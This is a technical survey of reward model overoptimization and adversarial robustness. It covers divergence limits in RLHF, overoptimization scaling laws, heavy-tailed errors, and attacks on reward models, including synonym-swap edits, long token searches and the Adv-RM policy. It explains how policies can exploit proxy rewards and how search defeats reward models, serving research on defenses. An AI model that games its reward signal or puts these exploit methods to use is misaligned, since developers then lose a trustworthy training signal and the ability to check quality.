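In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. Defenders would enter a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would look for a clear picture of a bird that the classifier labels a bicycle, or the reverse, and a single such picture would break the defense. Brown and colleagues chose the task because people find it easy on almost any image and existing classifiers could reach perfect accuracy on it when nobody was attacking.

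The contest was fully white-box, so attackers would have the code, the training procedure and the weights. They could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, edit pictures together or use a generative model, as Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*.

At least three people would then judge each picture, and they had to be unanimous. Each judge had to answer "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other, so a picture of a bird riding a bicycle would not count. Each also had to feel confident that no other judge would disagree. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and could not be a toy or a painting. These rules favor the defender, and Brown and Olsson write that they wanted to make the defender's job as easy as possible.

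To rule out classifiers that always abstain, the organizers set an entry test on a private collection of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. The main text of the paper requires 80% accuracy on this test, while the appendix requires perfect accuracy on 80% of the pictures and lets the classifier abstain on the rest. The appendix's version is much stricter about errors, and it matches how the organizers later reported results. A new defense also had to withstand every previously submitted adversarial picture.

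A review board would "stake" promising defenses by attaching a small prize for breaking them. The first staked defense to survive 90 days would win half of the total prize money, and attackers would get the other half. The organizers would publish each week's attacks, and defenders could appeal if they thought a picture was ambiguous. Because people had to check every picture, each team could submit at most ten attacks a day.

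The organizers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: 1,000 images with small ℓ∞ changes, 1,000 rotated and shifted images, and 100 images with small ℓ2 changes. Classifiers could abstain on 20% of the images. An undefended network trained on ImageNet scored 92% on the rotated and shifted images but only 2% and 4% on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. In January 2019, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Lehigh universities scored at least 95% on all three attacks. That December, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defense that scored 100% on all three.

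A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attackers. Brown and colleagues themselves wrote a few-line defense that added random noise to the input and rounded the classifier's output to 0 or 1. It stopped both norm-bounded attacks without making the classifier any more robust, because one attack needs a steady decision boundary and the other needs scores that change gradually.

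The main contest of the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge may never have taken place. According to the project site as of November 2025, the organizers were still verifying the December 2019 result and preparing to launch the full version. The site lists no staked defense, outside attack or prize. There may have been activity elsewhere, but the contest has left no visible evidence on whether any classifier can go 90 days without a confident mistake, which it was meant to test.

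### How the threat models nest

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) orders threat models by which inputs they allow. The unrestricted threat model is the widest and includes every input that people and the classifier label differently. The perceptual threat model lies inside it and allows any change to a natural image that people can't notice. The attacker must keep d*(x, x′), a measure of how different two images look to a person, below some threshold. Lp attacks and slight spatial distortions fall almost entirely within this perceptual set. A patch pasted onto a picture can be obvious without changing what the picture shows, so it falls outside the perceptual set but inside the unrestricted one. A 30-degree rotation presumably does too.

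The nesting assumes that the Lp radius is small. People certainly noticed the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within a certified radius.

Nobody can compute d* directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues substitute LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images. They also use it for adversarial training. In their tests, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgments of which changes were visible. But the bound now depends on a network's estimate of human perception, which can also be wrong.

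*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) uses "unrestricted" in a narrower sense. It describes a contest that did run, with 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. Contestants had to modify photographs the organizers supplied. In the first two stages, the score was the product of success rate, naturalness and closeness to the original, and people judged the final stage. The organizers included closeness to stop teams from submitting pictures found online, which the bird-or-bicycle rules would have allowed. The winning team used an ℓ∞ attack and looked for the smallest radius that worked.

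Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, met this lack of precision throughout the literature and proposed a stricter definition. The attacker starts from an image x that the model classifies correctly and transforms it into x′, with no Lp limit on the pixels. People must give x′ the same label as x, and the model must give it a different one. People must also find x′ about as genuine as a real image:

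|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a person's rating, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues set Δ to 0.2. They exclude images generated from scratch, such as Song and colleagues' digits, because those have no original to compare with.

They then tested six published attacks, three that recolor images and three that use diffusion models, on 346 people, who each rated 50 real and 50 altered images. To pass, an attack needed positive evidence that its images and the real ones looked alike; failing to detect a difference in a small study was not enough. All six attacks failed. The best-rated attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real images in the same study, a gap more than five times the tolerance, and it fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. The attack that fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of images, had the worst rating, at −1.69.

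Judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest decide only what the picture shows, whether or not someone has edited it, while SCOOTER's judges also look for signs of editing. The contest's definition is more useful for reward models because a policy writes its responses from scratch, so there is no unedited version for them to match.

### From labels to rewards

A reward model gives a response y a score r(y), and the response has a true utility u(y). The obvious translation of Song and colleagues' definition would call y adversarial whenever r(y) ≠ u(y). This doesn't work, because adding 10 to every score would make every response "adversarial" without affecting training. An error appears only when two responses to the same prompt come out in the wrong order:

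r(y₁) > r(y₂) while u(y₁) < u(y₂)

The smallest adversarial example for a reward model is therefore a pair, as in Bukharin and colleagues' criterion.

Reward model errors also vary in degree, since a response can be slightly overrated, whereas a classifier either mislabels a picture of a bird as a bicycle or does not. Any reward model will misrank some pairs of nearly equal responses, so the defense would lose immediately in a contest where one error breaks it. It is more useful to measure how much utility is lost when a search is guided by the scores, which depends on the direction of the error.

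Suppose three responses have true utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and the reward model scores them correctly except for one error of 4 points. If it overrates the worst response, that response scores 4 and the search selects it, for a loss of 3. If it underrates the best response, that response scores −1 and the search selects the second best, for a loss of 1. The reward model misranks two of the three pairs in both cases, so its pairwise accuracy is the same. If it underrates the worst response or overrates the best, the search still selects the best response.

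An attacker in the bird-or-bicycle contest could win with either an overestimate or an underestimate, but a policy in training benefits only from responses that the reward model rates too highly compared with the alternatives. Optimization steers the policy away from underrated responses, so underestimates do serious damage mainly when they cover all of the good responses at once. This is equivalent to overrating everything else, because only differences in reward matter.

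Meaning-preserving changes are harder to define for responses than for images. Rotating a picture of a bird doesn't change its correct label, but rewriting a response in a warmer or more confident tone may make it better or worse for the reader even if the content stays the same. If the score rises after such a change, a developer has to decide whether the response improved before concluding that the reward model's score is wrong.

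Nonsense inputs are easier to classify when the target is a reward model rather than an image classifier. The contest's judges would have thrown out a picture of static because it shows neither a bird nor a bicycle. But a page of gibberish is a bad answer to a question, so a reward model that scores it highly, as happens in some deliberate attacks, has made a clear error. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is therefore a closer parallel to reward exploitation than its place outside the definition would suggest. Their search raised the network's score with no term to keep the images readable, and it produced repeated fragments of the target object.

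A reward model also cannot abstain, because it must score every response the policy writes, including those on which people would disagree. At best, it can approximate abstaining by giving low scores to unfamiliar responses, which would keep the policy away from some good responses as well as bad ones.

The largest change from removing the norm ball is that someone has to judge whatever the search produces. For pictures of birds and bicycles, a few people can do this by looking. But developers train a reward model because they can't have people rate every response during training. If they had a judge that was reliable on any response and practical to consult each time, they could train the policy on its judgments instead.

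In SCOOTER, a study with 50 participants costs about £215 and yields 5,000 ratings, or about 4 pence each, and participants spend roughly ten seconds on an image. At that price, rating a million responses once each would cost around £43,000, and checking a page of text takes much longer than glancing at a photograph.

Automated judges are cheaper than human ones, but they can fail on the adversarial images they are meant to judge. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same images to GPT-4o, a multimodal model. It rated 96% of the real images as real, but caught only 29% of the altered images from the attack that came closest to fooling people. Standard measures of image quality did worse, and ranked the most conspicuous attack first. Song and colleagues' second classifier had a similar weakness. It was supposed to keep each generated image in its intended class, but people confirmed the class of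 only about half of the images meant to show the digit 1.

Developers can notice that something has gone wrong without judging every output. If an exploit appears in 10% of a policy's responses, a person who reads 50 of them at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one example. Optimization tends to make a high-reward exploit common, so spot checks work better against a policy than against an attacker who needs only one success. The reader must still recognize the flaw, which is easy in a page of gibberish and much harder in a confident wrong answer.

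## How far a policy can move: limits on divergence instead of distance

The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far training moves a policy from its starting point. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses, regardless of what the responses say, so picturing the limit as a ball around the reference policy can be misleading.

Suppose a bilingual reference policy answers at random, half the time in English and half in French. A policy that always answers in French has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, even though its answers share hardly a word with the English ones. Another policy gives the same answers as the reference policy, but always with a misspelling that the reference policy makes once in a billion responses. Its divergence is 20.7 nats, although the text barely changes.

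A KL limit does restrict how often a policy can produce things that the reference policy hardly ever writes. Let q be the total probability that the reference policy gives to some kind of response, and s the share of that kind after training. Sorting all responses into two groups can only lower the divergence between two policies, so a policy within K nats of the reference must satisfy

s · log(s/q) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

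Therefore s is at most (K + log 2) / log(1/q). With a limit of 10 nats, a kind of response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can make up at most 4.6% of the policy's output, while one with a reference probability of one in a million can make up at most 77%. The limit allows every possible response but restricts how often the policy can produce improbable ones. A norm ball instead excludes most inputs completely and lets the attacker use any of the others every time.

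### The best policy for a given penalty

The earlier example with three outputs used the best policy for the RLHF objective, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), without deriving it. For a given prompt, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z, the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference policy, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

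Putting this expression into the objective in place of r(y) makes π₀ cancel out, which leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy. Researchers call it a tilted policy because it is the reference policy with probability shifted toward high rewards.

Tilting multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the first response's reward minus the second's. If all other responses score about the same, an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 10% once its reward exceeds theirs by 11.6β, which is only 1.16 points when β is 0.1. The formula describes the policy that maximizes the objective. PPO approximates that policy, and a training run may fall well short of it.

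### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has no β, but its divergence follows from n. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

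log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] is −1/n for the best of n draws. Sixteen samples give 1.84 nats and 1,000 samples give 5.91.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability, best-of-n can at most choose the better answer every time. The true divergence therefore never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single response. With n at 1,000 and δ at one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore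 reliable for long, varied answers but poor for prompts with a few likely answers.

### One exploit and two searches

Suppose that the reward model gives its highest scores to a certain kind of bad response, which the reference policy writes once in a million times. A policy that writes it 10% of the time and is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of

0.1 · log(0.1/10⁻⁶) + 0.9 · log 0.9 = 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06 nats

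Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of up to 5.9 nats, more than five times as much. But it can only return the exploit if one of the 1,000 draws contains it, which happens in about 0.1% of trials. A 10% chance would require about 105,000 draws, with a divergence of up to 10.6 nats.

Best-of-n's divergence comes from favoring high-scoring responses in general, and it can multiply the probability of any one response by at most n. The trained policy in the example multiplies the exploit's probability by 100,000 and lowers the probability of all other responses evenly. A developer therefore can't tell from a limit in nats whether an exploit will appear, so the threat model also has to specify the search procedure.

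A small KL budget allows the 1.06-nat policy, but training still has to find it. A run that samples 500,000 responses has about a 39% chance of sampling the exploit at least once, unless earlier updates have made it more common, which might happen if milder versions of the same flaw also score well. By contrast, someone who attacks a reward model directly can search for a single high-scoring text, usually without any KL penalty.

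The budget is also an average over prompts. If a policy used the exploit every time on 1% of prompts and behaved normally on the rest, its average divergence would be 0.14 nats. The average can therefore be low even when behavior on a few topics has changed completely.

### The overoptimization curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true quality changes with divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, and optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

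best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted the coefficients α and β to the data for each method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

With α at 1 and β at 0.25, to take round numbers, the best-of-n curve gives:

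| KL divergence | Samples (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 nats | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 9 nats | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 nats | about 24 million | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling achieves three-quarters of the possible gain with six samples. The gold score peaks at 4 nats, and by 16 nats the selected responses are no better than the reference policy's. With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would not peak until about 400 nats. The fitted coefficients differ between the methods, but PPO did use far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it.

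Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A policy can drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either score. A targeted change can also alter its behavior a lot while adding little divergence, as in the exploit example. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

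The α term covers the ordinary loss from selecting on noise. If a proxy were true utility plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. It did fall, so the proxy's errors cannot all have been noise of this kind. The researchers attribute most of the β term to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had smaller β, which suggests that they failed more gradually. Larger policies started with higher gold scores, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies.

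In the experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. It also made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. These results weaken the case for relying on the penalty, although stopping early is still useful when the gold score would otherwise collapse. Gao and colleagues warn that the findings could depend heavily on their training settings.

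Similar curves appear in training that has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the tilted-policy formula in reverse, treating β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward and fitting the policy directly to preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using models of three sizes and seven strengths of the KL constraint. The summaries, as judged by GPT-4, generally improved with divergence up to a point and then got worse. Runs with loose constraints often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

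The reinforcement learning curve from the OpenAI experiments fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but Rafailov and colleagues note that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence for a rise and fall is thus much stronger than for either formula.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization, but the 2022 experiments found no clean law for how much more. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. If developers have M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, then no policy can gain more than

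σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K comes from a general inequality about KL divergence. For normal rewards and any positive number t, the inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times as much KL divergence, which explains why the curves start out proportional to d.

The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidate answers to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about other answers. The gain can't exceed that from choosing the best of those candidates. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the data support a budget of at most 8.7 nats, and ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by only 2.3 nats.

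To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples or a tilted policy. With noise-free labels, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, while growth in proportion to M explained around half. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M).

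The theory explains a plateau in gold scores better than it explains a decline. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues assume that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the data. The average score of such a proxy equals the average true reward, so extra optimization is wasted but does no harm. Gold scores fall only when the proxy has worse errors than this estimate would.

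The experiments also didn't train any policies. The tilted policy reweighted the same 8,192 responses to each prompt, and an exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear in fewer than 1% of such sets. The law therefore describes searches among responses that the reference policy already writes fairly often, and is little help in predicting what happens when training gradually makes a rare response common.

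### When errors have heavy tails

The exploit example had one rare kind of response with a high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when increasingly rare responses have increasingly large errors. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential e⁻ᵗˣ with t above zero, and light-tailed otherwise.

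Their theorem applies when the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. For any target average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets the target and stays within the limit. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence has about the same average utility as the reference policy. The average proxy reward can therefore become very large while the responses barely improve. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of utility.

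The proof takes a little probability from ordinary responses and moves it to those with a proxy reward above some threshold. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail. The reference policy then exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. Raising this to 1% of responses adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, raising the share above it to 0.001% also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. For each unit of probability moved, a higher threshold increases the reward gained faster than it increases the divergence, so the same gain is possible with a divergence as close to zero as one likes.

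With a light tail, moving less probability to more extreme rewards does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain in average reward. If the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, moving 1% of the probability above 1,000 adds 10 to the average and requires a divergence of about 9.9 nats. Moving 0.001% above a million also adds 10, and requires 10 nats.

The formula for the tilted policy has the same problem. Z is the average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for every β when rewards are heavy-tailed, so the objective has no best policy.

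Kwa and colleagues prove two results for light tails. First, a policy with limited divergence can gain only a limited amount, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Second, if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true utility of the best policy without bound, so overoptimization does not occur.

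These results concern which policies exist, not which ones training finds. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence than settle on one of their low-divergence policies. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score by making a rare exploit more extreme without increasing the divergence. Limiting rewards to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but can introduce errors where the true stakes are extreme, as in stock trading.

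A reward model that takes texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. They can still look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy might reach, which is what matters here. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

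Because sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against a typical 0.33, but Llama's probability of generating it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. A KL limit is therefore very effective against this sort of input, but much weaker against the exploit in the earlier example. The reference policy already produces that exploit occasionally, so a policy can produce it 10% of the time with a divergence of 1.06 nats.

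Light tails and independence together should rule out overoptimization, yet every proxy plotted in the OpenAI experiments showed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails, because the features that earn a response an undeserved score may also make it worse. Their example shows that a slight dependence is enough. Utility has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy equals utility except for responses within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of utility, and all the tails are light. But a very high score almost always comes from a middling response with lucky noise, because a response good enough to earn that score without noise is far rarer. However strict the selection, the chosen responses end up at most about one standard deviation better than average.

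Their measurements cover two reward models from several years ago, and the search examined only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. They also measured the models' scores rather than the errors in those scores. They think light-tailed scores rarely hide heavy-tailed errors, but they can't rule it out.

### A limit that counts rare outputs more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the policy's responses. When training makes a response 100,000 times more likely, its term is log 100,000, or about 11.5, in the KL average and about 100,000 in the chi-squared average. Both averages weight that term by the response's probability under the policy.

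The difference reverses the comparison between the two searches:

| Policy | Frequency of the exploit | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit raised to 10% | 10% | 1.06 | about 10,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.1% | up to 5.9 | up to about 500 |

By KL divergence, the policy full of exploits has moved less than best-of-1,000. By chi-squared divergence it has moved about twenty times as far. (For best-of-n, the same density as before gives a chi-squared divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1.)

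The main argument for chi-squared is that it yields a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation of ρ, above zero, over the reference policy's responses. They measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference policy, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Optimization might raise only the remainder, but by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from one policy to another can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. Any gain in the proxy beyond the most the remainder could contribute must therefore come from a gain in true reward.

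With ρ at 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44. Best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77, but the guaranteed gain drops to 0.19, and best-of-32 has no guaranteed gain. If the errors were normal and independent of utility, the true gain from best-of-16 would be about 1.4. The guarantee is much lower because it covers every pattern of error that the correlation allows. For the policy that uses the exploit 10% of the time, the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if the average proxy reward rose by more than 60 standard deviations.

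This partly answers the earlier worry that accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of accuracy on optimized ones. Developers can estimate ρ by having people rate responses from the reference policy, and the theorem gives a range of policies for which that estimate is enough, though the range is quite small.

The guarantee also holds for heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, raising the threshold from 1,000 to one million cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million, so the policies with the lowest KL divergence have the highest chi-squared divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a similar chi-squared penalty by optimizing for the worst true reward that the correlation allows.

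Both kinds of limit treat rare bad responses and rare good ones alike. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy that learned to produce it 10% of the time would have the same chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. A strict chi-squared limit rules out most exploits of this kind, but also much of what a developer might want reinforcement learning to achieve.

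The experimental evidence for chi-squared in RLHF is modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between the KL runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.27, against 0.07 for chi-squared. The more consistent results are an advantage, but most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. They also used the larger model's scores to choose the best settings, and a developer has no equivalent. They did not train a policy directly on the larger model because they found that enough optimization could exploit it as well.

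Laidlaw and colleagues argue that what the divergence compares matters more for systems that act over many steps. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, and small differences can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy trained on a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time this took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. No strength of penalty on action probabilities produced a policy better than the reference. Penalties on the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation, cut the loss in true reward by about a third. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ once a model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

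## Deliberate attacks on reward models compared

Someone who attacks a reward model directly needs only a response that the model overrates. They can write one by hand, edit existing text, or train a policy to produce one. An attack's success rate means little unless we know how freely the attacker could write and how long the search lasted.

### Known flaws in a fixed test

The most restricted attacker submits responses prepared in advance. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with one sound response and one deliberately flawed one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the sound answers. A language model then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an earlier benchmark. The 13 kinds of flaw include citing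 fake authorities, leaving out a necessary step of reasoning, and answering a related but different question. In the legal pairs, the two responses are almost the same length in words on average, so a preference for long answers can't explain most errors.

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was much lower on some types of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2, which has 3 billion parameters, chose correctly 74% of the time overall, but only 21% of the time when the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats. Larger models were not always more accurate, since the largest scored 79.9% and another 3-billion-parameter model scored 82.8%.

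HARVE is a method for repairing such errors without retraining. It relies on the fact that these reward models compute the score as w·h, where h is a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and response, and w is a fixed list of weights. For each kind of flaw, Liu and colleagues take the known pairs that the model gets wrong and average the change in h from the sound response to the flawed one. Scaled to length 1, this average gives a direction v. With a single direction, the edit is

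w_new = w − α(w·v)v

Suppose h has two features, accuracy and confident tone, with weights of 1 and 2. The flawed responses lose 0.6 in accuracy and gain 0.8 in tone, which raises the score by 1. With α at 1, the weights become 1.6 and 1.2, and the same change leaves the score unchanged. With α at 1.25, they become 1.75 and 1, and the change lowers the score by 0.25. Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5.

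The edit improved accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's text, but its per-model results imply nearly 24. On the other kinds, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points. A developer needs examples of a flaw before HARVE can remove it. If the model in the example also overrated flattery, and none of the known pairs differed in flattery, the weight on flattery would not change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't cover every failure, and they did not train a policy on the edited models.

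### Small edits and the size of the search

Unlike a fixed test, an attacker who edits a response can react to the reward model's scores. Bukharin and colleagues tried two editing attacks that other researchers had designed for text classifiers. The first, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. They used it to generate up to 100 versions of each response and kept those that the reward model scored highest. The second, StyleAdv, rewrites the whole response in another style, such as Shakespearean English or satire.

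The synthetic experiments used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the target and one with 70 billion as the gold standard. On 128 test prompts, the synonym swaps made the two models disagree in 18.8% of cases about which response was better, and the style rewrites never did. Under the stricter criterion, which requires the gold model to give the attack a very low score, neither attack succeeded on any prompt.

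These low figures come from a small search of 100 versions, so they do not show that reward models resist editing. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested a much larger search. The attack started from responses that people had rejected and that the reward model also ranked below the preferred response. At each step, it generated 256 edited versions, scored them all and continued from the best 16, for up to 512 steps. It succeeded when an edited response outscored the preferred one.

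The reward model had 3 billion parameters and no special training against attacks. Random edits to characters and words succeeded in 93% of cases. Token replacements guided by the model's gradients succeeded in 95%. Replacements that a language model suggested as plausible in context succeeded in 99%, even though this method needs no access to the reward model's weights. It was also the quickest, averaging 49 steps, or about 12,000 scored versions.

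Tamber and colleagues did not have a judge reread the edited responses, so they assume that editing a rejected response leaves it worse than the preferred one. This is safe when the edits turn the text into nonsense, as they often did, but less certain when the replacements are plausible, and they note that some single replacements may be valid in context. A longer search also changes more of the text. After 49 replacements, a short response may have little in common with the original, in which case the attacker is no longer norm-bounded in any useful sense. The experiment shows that a long series of local edits can fool a reward model, but it can't separate the effect of searching longer from the effect of moving further from the original text.

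An attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts they can make, even when each attempt makes only one change. Tamber and colleagues also inserted random, unrelated sentences into good responses and counted a success whenever the score went up. This happened in 2.3% of trials, which is the success rate for an attacker who picks one sentence at random and submits it. If trials were independent, an attacker who tried 100 sentences on a response would have about a 90% chance of finding one that raised the score. Some responses are probably easier to attack than others, so the real figure may be lower.

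### A policy trained to make two reward models disagree

An attacker with more freedom can write the whole response. Bukharin and colleagues' attack, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that get a high score from the target reward model and a low score from a second one. The second model stands in for a judge, because a high score from the target might just mean that the response is good.

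After putting the two models' scores on the same scale, Adv-RM gives the attacking policy a reward of

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

where r₁ is the target's score and r₂ is the second model's. The policy receives this reward only if r₁ is above the average for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it receives r₁ minus a large constant. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the second model's opinion counts far more than the target's once the response has passed the threshold.

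With λ at 10 and the threshold at 0, a response that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 earns a reward of 20.5. A response that they score at 3 and 1 earns −7, although the target scores it much higher. Without the threshold, a response that both models scored at −3 would earn 27, so the policy could get high rewards for responses that do not fool the target. This may explain why success under the strict criterion fell from 93% to 0% in a test without the threshold. In a test without the unequal weights, it fell to 16%.

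Bukharin and colleagues also tried an ordinary policy as an attacker. They trained it only to raise the target's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first two columns cover the synthetic test prompts, with the gold model as judge. In the last three, people judged attacks on large reward models that developers use.

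| Attack | Synthetic, standard | Synthetic, strict | Skywork 27B | Nemotron 70B | Nemotron 340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | 18.8 | 0 | 20 | 13 | 18 |
| Style rewrites | 0 | 0 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Overoptimized policy | 7.6 | 1.3 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
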